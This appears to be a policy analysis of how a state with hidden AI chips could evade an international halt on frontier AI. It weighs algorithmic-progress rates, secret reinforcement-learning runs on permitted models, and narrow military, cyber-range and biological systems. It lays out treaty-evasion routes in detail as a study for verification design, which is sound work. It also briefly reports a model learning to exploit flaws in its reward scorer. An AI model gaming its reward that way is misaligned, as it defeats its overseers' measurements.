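| Source of the rate | Yearly gain | Tenfold gap | Hundredfold gap |
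|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | 1.57 times | 5.1 years | 10.2 years |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3 times | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 times | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
| Epoch AI's best guess | 10 times | 1.0 year | 2.0 years |
| MIRI, median | 16 times | 0.8 years | 1.7 years |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60 times | 0.6 years | 1.1 years |

A 180-day run on the smallest reference stock would be nearly 70 times smaller than the frontier run that the trend projects for October 2026, so the last column roughly shows that stock's position if the frontier stopped advancing now. The times are until the final run can start and don't include the run itself.

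Because the formula uses logarithms, the choice among the high estimates makes little difference. Raising the rate of algorithmic progress from 16-fold to 60-fold a year brings the crossing forward by about six months, while lowering it from threefold to 1.5-fold delays the crossing by seven years. The important question for anyone designing a halt is therefore whether the agreement can push the rate well below threefold.

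The table holds only if methods keep improving during the agreement as fast as they did before it, and if the improvements reach the cheating state. MIRI's draft treaty would ban research into better training methods. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, guesses that the world's effort on frontier research would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level. If the logarithm of the yearly gain fell in proportion, every crossing time would be ten times as long at 10 per cent effort. A hundredfold gap would take 42 years instead of 4.2, and even a 60-fold yearly gain would shrink to 1.5-fold.

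That is probably too optimistic, because the remaining researchers could work on the most promising ideas first, so a tenth of the effort should produce more than a tenth of the progress. Scher's guess also depends on prison sentences, social stigma and the loss of investors, none of which would deter a laboratory working on its government's orders. Such a project would no longer get ideas from outside, but its own research could continue at full strength.

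MIRI's high rates apply, if at all, only until the project matches the best model others have already built. After that, the slower rates apply. The formula also works only for a fixed target, so it doesn't apply to a state trying to match declared projects that keep adding chips.

### Who gains from a better method

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, distinguish two effects of cheaper training. The access effect is that a given capability takes less investment, so more people can reach it. Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, because of better methods and cheaper chips. The performance effect is that a given investment produces a better model, so whoever has the most compute can reach capabilities that nobody had before. Both effects occur at once,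 so a capability can spread widely while the same few companies remain ahead.

Under a managed pace, the performance effect keeps the declared projects ahead. Suppose a hidden project starts with a hundredth of their compute, and everyone's methods improve threefold a year. The declared projects also double their compute every year, while the hidden project's compute stays fixed. After 4.2 years, the hidden project can train the model that the leaders had at the start, but the leaders now have more than 1,800 times its compute. The state is far from matching the frontier, but it has succeeded if it only wanted a particular capability that the leaders had at the start.

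The leaders have also had those 4.2 years to build defences with better models. Pilz and colleagues give the example of security tools that find software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. They doubt this works everywhere, and suggest that even a very capable protein model might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker model.

A halt removes the performance effect for everyone who complies. Pilz and colleagues discuss what happens when a technology reaches a performance ceiling, as programs for reading handwritten digits did in the early 2000s, when they passed 99 per cent accuracy. The leaders can't get much better, so more efficient training mostly helps others catch up. A halt creates a similar ceiling by law, and the access effect then brings the hidden project up to it. Unlike a technical ceiling, though, a legal one doesn't stop a project that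 violates it. Once the hidden project passes the ceiling, each further improvement in methods increases the cheating state's lead over those who comply.

The rest of the world would still have more chips. As Pilz and colleagues note, even at a ceiling, an owner of many chips can run more copies of a model, or faster ones, and use them for defence. Whether this could make up for the hidden model's higher quality would depend on how far that model exceeded the ceiling.

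Pilz and colleagues first assume that everyone has access to the same methods, then relax that assumption. OpenAI described the architecture and data of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost nothing about either for GPT-4 in 2023. Such secrecy widens a leader's advantage. Plan A would end the secrecy by making research public, so the declared projects' lead would have to come almost entirely from their chips.

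### Gains that appear only at large scale

By the usual estimate, language-model training became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the inventions responsible. They removed improvements from a small modern model one at a time and measured how much more compute it needed. Most of the improvements reduced compute by less than a factor of two. Together, they reduced it by a factor of 7.9 relative to an LSTM, the kind of network researchers used for language before the Transformer replaced it in 2017. Multiplying the separate savings gives a factor of 21.7, so the improvements overlap.

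They then trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage grew with scale. It needed 7.9 times less compute to reach a modest loss target and 29 times less to reach a lower one. They extrapolated the curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which they use as the typical training budget of a notable model in 2023. At that scale, switching to Transformers reduces the compute needed by a factor of 352. Hoffmann's rule for balancing model size against training text, which also saves more at larger scales, multiplies that reduction by 3.7, and all other changes multiply it by 2.6. The total reduction is about 3,360-fold, and the two scale-dependent changes account for 88 per cent of it on a logarithmic scale. For someone training at 10^16 FLOP, the decade's progress might have reduced the compute needed by a factor of only 20.

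The largest Transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters, so the figures for 2023 come from a very long extrapolation, which Epoch AI calls heroic. These figures are also sensitive to how well the LSTMs were tuned, and they leave out post-training and better data.

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that new methods help developers with a lot of compute more than those with little. This offers a treaty little reassurance, because none of the reference stocks is small by their standard. In 180 days, even 10,000 H100e perform over 4,000 times as much computation as their 2023 compute budget. A project of that size could take full advantage of the Transformer and of Hoffmann's rule. It would miss out only on methods that start to help at scales beyond its reach, and nobody has shown how many such methods exist.

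The results suggest that progress under a halt would be uneven. A project that had 2023's compute all along would have made a 352-fold gain from the Transformer and at most about a tenfold gain from everything else Gundlach and colleagues counted. Even if that tenfold gain had come entirely between 2017 and 2023, it would amount to about 1.5-fold a year, close to Patel and Han's rate. At that pace, a hundredfold gap would take 12 years to close, but another advance as large as the Transformer might close it almost at once. An average yearly gain hides this risk, because a single discovery could eliminate the inspectors' margin even after a decade of slow progress.

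Compute also limits the discovery of such methods. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and an important idea may look unimpressive until someone tries it at scale. Gundlach and colleagues therefore expect limits on compute to slow both the search for better methods and their use. Such limits could slow a cheating state's own search but also give it an advantage over others, because under a halt its hidden chips might be the only ones available for testing a new method in a large training run.

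### Restricting research, or relying on chips

One response is to ban research, which Scher and colleagues propose alongside their limit on compute. Scher lists 28 measures that could help enforce the restrictions, including rewards and asylum for whistleblowers, interviews with researchers, auditors stationed inside AI companies, and automated reviews of their code. Enforcers would need to watch perhaps tens of thousands of people, which is a manageable number.

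The main objection is that this research is very hard to detect. Many useful ideas began as experiments on a handful of chips, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. Large experiments would be easier to detect, but a state that has already hidden 100,000 chips could run them there. AI systems may also be doing most of the research by the time any treaty takes effect, and inspectors can't interview hidden copies of a model. A ban would probably be effective at stopping open research, which would deprive the hidden project of outside help, but much less effective at stopping research inside the project.

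Plan A relies less on stopping ideas. Its regulators try to make most progress in the declared projects come from bigger training runs rather than better methods, because a hidden project can copy a method but not a data centre. Suppose the parties want the frontier's effective compute to grow 4.8-fold a year. Each year, they could combine 3-fold better methods with 1.6-fold more compute, or 1.5-fold better methods with 3.2-fold more compute. After four years, the frontier would be the same either way, but a hidden project with a fixed stock of compute that used all the published research would be 81 times as effective as at the start in the first case and about five times as effective in the second.

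Critics object that the plan might not keep the gains from better methods that low. Someone could still discover a far more efficient way to train AI, and the transparency rules would then make it available to every covert project. The plan's supporters expect companies to look less hard for better methods if they can't keep them secret. But Google published the Transformer, and its competitors built an industry on it, so the chance to keep a method secret can't be the only reason people look for one. Regulators would also have to judge borderline cases, such as a dataset that a company says only makes its model more pleasant to use but that also seems to make it more capable.

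Supporters reply that the plan does restrain research to some extent, and that much of what makes a training run efficient is hard to transfer. A project can read about a huge library of reinforcement-learning tasks without having the library, and software closely fitted to one type of chip may be of little use on a mixed collection of smuggled ones. This seems right for ordinary improvements, but a new architecture can be described in a short paper. If one cut the compute needed a hundredfold, the declared projects would gain at least as much as the hidden one and keep their lead. But the hidden project could then reach a capability that had previously required a hundred times its compute, possibly years before its rivals expected to need a defence.

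## Further training of models that are already permitted

A hidden project can take a model that the state may lawfully hold and improve it in secret, instead of building one from nothing. Pre-training has usually been the most expensive part of building a model, and the project avoids that expense by starting with a model that is already pre-trained.

Permitted models are easy to get. Users had downloaded DeepSeek's R1 model 10.9 million times, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. MIRI's draft treaty would leave such models in use, and even under Plan A's secrecy a government could order one of its own companies to hand over a copy. At one byte each, R1's 671 billion parameters would fit on a single portable drive, which an inspector counting chips wouldn't notice.

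Under a halt, a project that further trains a permitted model saves most of the time it would otherwise spend catching up. If it starts from the best permitted model, any improvement gives it a better model than any the halt permits. If the best model belongs to a rival, the project can start from an open-weight model that is a few months behind.

### What fine-tuning and reinforcement learning consume

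Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a small set of chosen examples, often worked solutions. DeepSeek fine-tuned R1's base model on about 800,000 examples, which Epoch AI estimates at 6.4 billion tokens. Training on them twice would take about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, a thousandth of the base model's pre-training. At 40 per cent utilisation, 1,000 H100e could do that in two hours. Good examples are harder to get than the compute, but a stronger model can write them. Epoch AI suggests this may be why companies such as OpenAI keep their models' reasoning secret.

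Reinforcement learning uses more compute because the model has to generate the answers it trains on. In DeepSeek's version, the model answers each question several times, a program scores the answers, and training makes the better-than-average ones more likely. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (Wilhelm, 2026) divides the compute into generating answers, updating the model and scoring the answers. A larger model uses more compute per token, so a fixed amount of compute allows fewer answers or updates.

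The method works best when a computer can check the answer, for example by running code against a set of tests. DeepSeek also tried rewarding helpfulness as scored by another model. The reward kept rising while performance on programming contests fell, because the model being trained had learned to exploit flaws in the scoring. A state would therefore find it easier to train a model to break into software than to give sound strategic advice.

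DeepSeek used 147,000 chip-hours on H800s to turn its base model into R1, according to a supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). At $2 an hour, that cost $294,000. It added about 5 per cent to the 2.788 million chip-hours that the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives for training the base model. DeepSeek spent 101,000 of the 147,000 chip-hours on R1-Zero, an experimental version that learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone, 5,000 on creating fine-tuning examples, and 41,000 on training R1 itself. The two reinforcement-learning runs used 512 chips and lasted less than 12 days altogether.

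The addition was even smaller as a share of operations, because reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently. At the 5 to 20 per cent utilisation that Epoch AI assumes for this stage, DeepSeek's reinforcement learning took between 2.5 × 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP, or roughly 1 to 3 per cent of the base model's 3 × 10^24. In January 2025, before DeepSeek disclosed the chip-hours, Epoch AI estimated a much higher share of about 20 per cent. That would have required each chip to perform 1.7 × 10^15 operations per second during R1-Zero's training, far more than chips achieve in reinforcement learning. Epoch AI had to guess how many attempts the model made in each round, and warned that this was its largest source of uncertainty.

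The $294,000 doesn't cover all the experiments behind R1. DeepSeek first tested its approach on a model with 30 billion parameters, using older A100 chips.

### A worked example

Suppose the permitted model took 10^26 FLOP to train, which is within Epoch AI's range for Claude Opus 4. A secret post-training run of 10^24 FLOP would use 1 per cent as much compute, roughly the proportion DeepSeek spent on R1. The time it takes depends mainly on utilisation:

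| Utilisation | 1,000 H100e | 10,000 H100e |
|---|---|---|
| 40% (typical of pre-training) | 29 days | 3 days |
| 20% | 59 days | 6 days |
| 10% | 117 days | 12 days |
| 5% | 234 days | 23 days |

The lower three rows are more realistic for reinforcement learning. Even in those rows, 1,000 H100e could finish the run in two to eight months. Pre-training the same model from scratch would take them eight years at 40 per cent utilisation.

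A stock of 1,000 H100e is a tenth of the smallest reference stock. The chips would cost about $31 million and draw about a megawatt. Under MIRI's draft, a state could assemble them from 63 of the permitted 16-chip sets. Scattering the chips would hinder further training less than it would hinder pre-training.

A state with many more chips couldn't finish the same run much faster. A model writes each attempt one token at a time, and in the standard method each round of attempts can't start until the model has been updated from the previous one. Epoch AI estimated that R1-Zero went through about 8,000 rounds, with attempts averaging 4,000 tokens. At 50 tokens per second, writing the attempts alone would take more than seven days, however many chips the state used. DeepSeek's actual run took 198 hours, just over eight days. Extra chips are more useful for making more attempts in each round or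 training a larger model.

The run might use up the available problems first. 10^24 FLOP would be enough for about 840 million attempts of 4,000 tokens each, by Epoch AI's formula for R1. With 53,000 maths problems, the size of one public collection, the model would attempt each one nearly 16,000 times.

### Tools and longer reasoning

Some improvements to a model need little or no training. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) measures such improvements by their compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more training compute a model would need to improve by the same amount without them. For example, if a model with a new tool performs as well as a model without the tool that used 20 times as much training compute, the gain is 20.

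| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain on some tasks | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of each use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a model to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | More than 20 | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Asking the model to reason step by step | More than 9 | None | 10 times |
| Generating 100 answers and picking the best with a second model | More than 26 | 0.05% | 200 times |
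| Letting the model act as an agent that learns from its mistakes | More than 10 | None | About 80 times |
| Fine-tuning a small model on a larger model's explanations | About 10 | 2.5% | Unchanged |

Most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues studied had gains of more than fivefold. With effective compute growing 15-fold a year, a fivefold gain equals about seven months of frontier progress and a 20-fold gain about 13 months, though only on the tasks in question. The researchers took their figures from other people's papers, had little confidence in any single one, and didn't know how large the combined gain would be.

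These figures are now mainly of historical interest, because the models of 2026 already use tools and reason at length. A state that starts from one of them can't get the same gains again. It can still build tools for its own purposes, such as software that lets the model test an attack on a copy of a rival's network. It can also let the model reason for longer, which shifts the compute needed from training the model to running it.

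### How results grow with reinforcement-learning compute

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, ran the largest systematic study of this question at the time. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on maths problems and measured the share of unseen problems that it solved. The results followed an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)

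R is the success rate after C chip-hours of reinforcement learning, and R₀ is the rate before it. A is the ceiling that the rate approaches with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute that gives half the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. In one comparison, the best recipe had a B of about 2. At that value, three times C_mid gives 90 per cent of the possible gain and ten times C_mid gives 99 per cent, after which more compute adds almost nothing unless something else changes.

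The performance ceiling depends on the training method. Calculating the model's final layer in a more precise number format raised it from 52 to 61 per cent. Allowing longer attempts also raised it, although progress was slower at first. A project near its ceiling may therefore gain more from a better training method than from more chips.

Khatri and colleagues also fitted the curve to the first 50,000 chip-hours of a run and correctly forecast the next 50,000. A hidden project could use the same method to abandon a poor recipe early. The whole study took more than 400,000 hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips, and 10,000 H100e could do the same amount of computation in about four days.

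### How much post-training the permitted models have already had

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that in small models trained to play chess, each tenfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute added roughly the same amount to the success rate until the run got close to its ceiling. If this holds for large models, the value of a secret run depends on how much of the same training the permitted model has already had.

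If the model's developer had already spent 10^24 FLOP on reinforcement learning, the secret 10^24 FLOP run would double that total and give about 30 per cent of the gain from a tenfold increase. If the developer had already spent 8 × 10^25 FLOP, the same run would give about 0.5 per cent of that gain.

Frontier companies don't seem to publish how they split compute between pre-training and post-training, and the available figures for 2026 are weak. The newsletter Signal to Noise puts post-training at 80 per cent of the compute used to train frontier language models, but it is unclear how anyone measured this. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a blog post by a company that sells AI services, reports that the coding-software firm Cursor used more compute on reinforcement learning for its Composer 1.5 model than was used to pre-train the base model. Both figures fit a trend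 towards more compute for post-training. Khatri and colleagues report that OpenAI increased its reinforcement-learning compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3, two of its early reasoning models.

Theory and small experiments suggest that reinforcement learning should get a lower share of compute. Shen and colleagues calculated that its best share rose from about 20 to 28 per cent of total compute as their models grew. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026), a mathematical study, finds that pre-training should get the largest share, and that the best share for reinforcement learning rises and then falls as the budget grows.

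If companies now spend around a quarter of their compute on post-training, a secret run of 1 per cent will not make the model much better overall. It could still greatly improve a skill that the developer neglected or deliberately avoided. For example, a model never trained to attack networks would start with little skill at it, and extra compute can improve a skill most at that stage.

### Drawing out ability, or adding it

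Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches a model anything new. Much of the evidence uses pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. According to Shen and colleagues, a 2025 study by Yue and colleagues found that base models matched or beat their reinforcement-trained versions when k was large. On this view, the base model could already find the answers, and training only made it find them more often.

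Other experiments suggest the opposite. Yuan and colleagues, also in 2025, found that reinforcement learning combined skills from pre-training into new ones. The ProRL project trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 16,000 chip-hours and, according to Khatri and colleagues, found solution strategies that the base model lacked. Sun and colleagues saw sudden breakthroughs on some problems and complete failure on others.

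Shen and colleagues used chess to test both views because they could check every move and see how likely the model was to choose it. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already favoured. On hard ones, it sometimes raised a correct move with a probability below 5 per cent into the model's top three choices. It also reinforced wrong moves. As a result, the models solved more puzzles on the first attempt, but the share solved within 16 attempts hardly changed for all except the smallest. The models also learned to consider more moves but not to look further ahead, and still struggled with lines of more than five moves.

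These experiments favour the view that reinforcement learning mostly draws out existing ability, if that includes the ability to find moves that the model would almost never have played without this training. The largest chess model had a billion parameters, and the largest runs used about 10^20 FLOP, a ten-thousandth of the compute used by the secret run in the example. Reinforcement learning might produce new abilities at larger scales.

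SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and that 18 months of gains therefore came from post-training alone. That is much more than R1's improvement over V3, which equaled about half a year of frontier progress. But OpenAI was using a new method with plenty of room for improvement, and it kept increasing the compute. A state might not get another 18 months of gains from a model that has already had this kind of training.

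The dispute matters less for a treaty than it first appears, because greater reliability can amount to a new capability. Suppose a job has 100 steps and a single mistake ruins it. Raising a model's success rate per step from 90 to 99 per cent would raise its chance of finishing the job from about one in 38,000 to more than one in three. The base model could in principle do the job too, but it would be useful only to someone who could check each step or run tens of thousands of attempts.

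The dispute matters more for abilities that the base model lacks altogether. If post-training can create those, a state could start from a weak model and make up the difference with time and chips. If it can't, the state needs a strong base model, which a treaty might be able to control.

### Why the base model largely fixes the risk

Reinforcement learning can only reward successes that occur. If a model succeeds once in 10,000 attempts and makes 16 attempts at each question, it will succeed at least once on about one question in 600. It learns nothing from the other questions, because every attempt at them gets the same score. A model that succeeds one time in ten will succeed at least once on about four questions in five, so it learns far more from the same chips.

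In Shen and colleagues' chess models, a lower loss after pre-training predicted better results after reinforcement learning, with a rank correlation between 0.93 and 0.99. Models that had trained on more games also improved faster. They found the same pattern when they trained a language model with a billion parameters on mathematical text. Khatri and colleagues found that a larger model, Llama 4 Scout, overtook their 8-billion-parameter model with one-sixth as much reinforcement-learning compute.

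Some weaknesses in the base model survive even heavy post-training. DeepSeek claims in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) that the model matched GPT-5 on reasoning tests after an increase in post-training compute. But it acknowledges that V3.2 knew less about the world than the leading closed models, which it attributes to less total training. The model also needed more tokens to match the quality of Gemini 3.0 Pro, and did worse on complex tasks. A state that wants help with mathematics or code could tolerate those gaps more easily than one whose project depends on obscure facts.

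The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* gives a reason to be sceptical about how much a state could gain from further training. Pre-training gives a model something to learn from at every token, while reinforcement learning may give it a single score after thousands of tokens. Reinforcement learning is therefore a poor way to acquire broad knowledge. It may still be a workable way to violate a treaty, because a state whose permitted model already has that knowledge can tolerate the inefficiency when training one narrow skill.

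*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* focuses on detecting large pre-training runs, though it warns that agreements may later have to cover post-training and inference. Scher and colleagues set a separate limit for further training of existing models, but inspectors enforcing it would have to look for much smaller groups of chips and would probably miss some. The damage from a missed run would depend mostly on the model it started from, and therefore on how capable models were when the treaty took effect.

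The parties can't easily correct that choice afterwards, because they could forbid the use of a model that turned out to be a dangerous starting point but couldn't recall the copies. A halt signed two years later would therefore give a state with even 1,000 hidden chips a better model to improve, unless the parties had kept the newer models' parameters from each other and from their own governments. Under a managed pace, each new permitted model raises the starting point again.

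## Military, cyber and biological systems that need less compute

The estimates so far concern general models, which can write code, make plans and answer questions on almost any subject. A government that hides chips may want a narrower system, such as one that guides drones better, breaks into a rival's computer networks or helps develop a biological weapon. If such a system needs only a thousandth of the compute of a frontier model, a treaty limit set for frontier models won't stop a state from building it.

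Some military and biological systems do need that little. The AI models that are best at breaking into networks, however, are frontier general models.

### What the Chinese military asks for

Militaries rarely explain what they want AI chips for, but their procurement documents can offer evidence. McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* draws on thousands of AI-related procurement documents that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) published over three years.

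These requests are for small amounts of compute. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen H100s to model electromagnetic and infrared characteristics using models from DeepSeek and Alibaba. In July 2025 the PLA asked for a server with Nvidia H20s to run simulations, possibly of weapons. The largest of these requests, from July 2024, was for 10 million core hours on a supercomputer with Nvidia's older V100 or A100 chips. One chip has many cores, so that request is hard to convert into chip hours. But even if each core hour meant an hour on a whole A100, 10,000 H100e could supply it in two weeks.

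Sixteen H100s is also the most that MIRI's draft treaty would let anyone keep outside a monitored facility. A PLA laboratory could therefore do this research under a halt without hiding anything from inspectors, provided it followed the treaty's rules on training.

These records reveal little about the PLA's total compute. The PLA published hundreds of requests for American AI hardware between 2023 and 2026, but the requests don't show what was delivered, and its most sensitive purchases presumably never appear in public. McFaul and Bresnick say they can't assess the scale of the PLA's use of American chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued that the PLA "simply can't rely" on them, and many of the documents do require domestic technology. The sixteen-chip order is evidence that some military research needs very little compute, but it doesn't show that the PLA has little.

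Military AI falls roughly into two groups. The first is perception and guidance models, which recognise a vehicle in an image, say, or keep a drone on course when an enemy jams its radio link. They have to be small, because they run on whatever hardware the drone or missile can carry. There seems to be no public figure for the compute used to train one, but civilian image recognition gives a rough idea. The classifier that cost $5 to train in 2021 can't have needed more than about 4 × 10^18 FLOP, which is what $5 buys on a rented H100 today, when compute is cheaper. If a military version needed a thousand times as much, 10,000 H100e could train it in 17 minutes. Good pictures of the rival's equipment in bad weather and under camouflage would be much harder to get than the chips.

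The other group is planning and intelligence systems, for which the PLA is buying general models. One unit wanted a DeepSeek model to translate documents, extract information, analyse flight paths and compare images. In another document, the PLA asks for a DeepSeek-based system to command a group of unmanned vehicles, and in a third it asks for help with propaganda and "psychological attack". The base model for this kind of system uses far less training compute than frontier models. DeepSeek-V3, for example, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, less than a hundredth as much as Grok 4.

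McFaul and Bresnick note that civilian companies, not the Chinese government, build China's most capable models. They conclude that limiting the companies' compute would also slow the PLA. This also makes secret training less valuable, because a state can base its planning systems on models it already holds legally. It would need a better model only if the quality of the plans decided the outcome against an opponent who also used AI. How good that model had to be would then depend on the opponent's, and a small hidden stock of compute is unlikely to be enough while frontier models keep improving.

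### Why the best attackers are general models

AISI tests models on cyber ranges, which are imitation computer networks for practice attacks. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company's network. A complete attack on it has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to finish them.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that it finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint (a later version of the same model) finished in 6 of 10 attempts. That checkpoint also finished a second range, which no model had completed before,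 in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, the difference between three successes and six could easily be luck.

According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic didn't train Mythos Preview on security tasks, and its skill at them came from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous work. Anthropic (2026) describes a general language model whose scores rose sharply on many benchmarks, not only those for security. This makes sense because a model needs the same abilities to carry out an attack as to help a programmer. In both cases it has to read unfamiliar software, keep track of what it has tried and recover from mistakes over many hours.

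Small errors also add up over 32 steps. If a single failure ended the attempt, a model that got each step right 96 per cent of the time would finish about three attempts in ten, and one at 90 per cent would finish only about one in 30. The odds are better in real attempts, because the model can go back and try something else.

Nobody outside Anthropic knows how much compute it took to train Mythos Preview. If the model was typical of the frontier in April 2026, the trend from Grok 4 implies about 1.7 × 10^27 FLOP, nearly three times what 100,000 H100e could perform in an ideal 180-day run. With methods improving threefold a year, a state with 100,000 H100e could start a run to match Mythos Preview after about a year, and a state with 10,000 H100e could do so after about three. A state might not need to wait that long, because open-weight models were only four to seven months behind on cyber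 tasks in July 2026, and it could train one further in cyberattacks.

The lag matters more in cyber than in most fields. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models can reliably complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend. At the estimated rate, a hidden model a year behind the frontier could complete tasks only about a sixth as long.

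The cyber range results may overstate the danger to a government, because the model starts with access to the network, nobody is defending the network, and there is no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended systems, but says it can't be sure about well-defended ones. AISI expects better results with more inference, since performance was still rising at the limit of 100 million tokens per attempt.

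Sceptics also suspect Anthropic of exaggerating Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports their point that GPT-5.5 does about as well on a range of cyber benchmarks. This fairly counts against claims that Mythos Preview is unique, but it should not reassure an inspector, because it means a second company reached the same level within weeks.

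An attacker doesn't always need the best model. Lohn (2026), in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, describes a Chinese attacker who linked about twenty AI models, each with its own job, and used them against real victims. The tools and techniques were ordinary, but the AI could try many approaches, and most major break-ins exploit basic lapses such as default passwords. Remler (2026), in *Red Lines*, argues for judging Chinese models by what they can do rather than by how far they trail American ones, and finds that they can already contribute meaningfully to offensive operations. Lohn is more cautious and calls the risk of a large boost to Chinese intrusions "more hypothetical than realized" so far.

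Lohn also points out that a leader's progress can help a weaker attacker. When a strong model finds a flaw and its owner publishes a patch, anyone can study the patch, identify the flaw and attack whoever hasn't updated. Some systems are hard to shut down for updates, so they can stay exposed for a long time. Under a managed pace, the permitted models would find flaws faster than ever, and a state with a second-rate hidden model could exploit those that its rivals were slow to fix.

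### Biological models and the laboratory

Biology has many narrow models that take little compute to train. Researchers train them on proteins or DNA instead of ordinary text, and use them for tasks such as designing drugs. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* covers 1,196 of them. Training compute is known for only a small subset, where it ranges from 10^17 FLOP (about four minutes on one H100) to 10^24 FLOP.

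Biohub's *ESM3* reports that training the protein model ESM3 took just over 10^24 FLOP. NVIDIA's *EvolutionaryScale Debuts With ESM3 Generative AI Model for Protein Design* says this was roughly 25 times the compute used for its predecessor, ESM-2, so ESM-2 must have taken about 4 × 10^22 FLOP.

Evo 2, a DNA model, is larger, with 40 billion parameters and a training set of 9 trillion base pairs, according to *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026). The usual rule of six operations per parameter per token puts its training compute at 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP. This is consistent with Asimov Press's *Evo 2 Can Design Entire Genomes*, which reports that Evo 2 took about twice as much compute as ESM3 and 150 times as much as AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein shapes. The developers used about 2,000 H100s, so training would have taken about a month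 at 40 per cent utilisation.

Academic biologists regard these as large projects. *Language Modelling Techniques for Analysing the Impact of Human Genetic Variation* calls the training of the first Evo model "highly resource-intensive" because it took two weeks on 64 chips and another two weeks on 128. The smallest reference stock could supply the same number of chip-hours in an afternoon.

More chips would probably not make these models much better. Epoch AI judges that progress depends more on the amount and quality of data than on compute, and that compute may matter even less for misuse. ESM3 illustrates the shortage of data. Its developer, EvolutionaryScale, lists 771 billion unique training tokens. 10^24 FLOP is enough to train a model with 98 billion parameters on about 1.7 trillion tokens, so ESM3 must have been trained on each unique token about twice on average.

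US President Biden's 2023 executive order, since rescinded, required developers to report training runs above 10^23 FLOP if they used mainly biological sequence data, as Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* explains. The threshold for general models was a thousand times higher. ESM3 and Evo 2 are above the biological threshold, but AlphaFold and ESM-2 are below it. Biologists build on ESM-2 more often than on any other model. Of the 253 models in Epoch AI's database that started from an existing one, 58 started from ESM-2.

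Turning a computer design into a weapon still takes a lot of laboratory work, and general models might help with that. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of whether they do. The 153 participants had very little laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use the best models of mid-2025 with the safety filters turned off. For eight weeks, the participants worked without guidance on laboratory tasks that together model the production of a virus.

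Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the core tasks, against five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40 and 19 per cent. At the much lower rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. When they pooled all the tasks in a model, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. A large effect on novices is therefore unlikely, but the trial can't distinguish a modest effect from none.

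AI helped novices much more in tests at a desk than in the laboratory trial. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and that they beat experts on three of the four task sets where a comparison was possible. One likely reason for the gap is that laboratory skill is hard to convey in text. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model.

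Stronger models seem to give more help. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists two studies from 2024 that found no significant benefit, and a later trial in which Claude Opus 4 gave a 2.53-fold improvement and the cheaper Sonnet 4 a 1.70-fold one. There seems to be no published laboratory trial of 2026 models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes a small trial of the company's own model that covered only planning, and says laboratory trials for more capable models are at an early stage.

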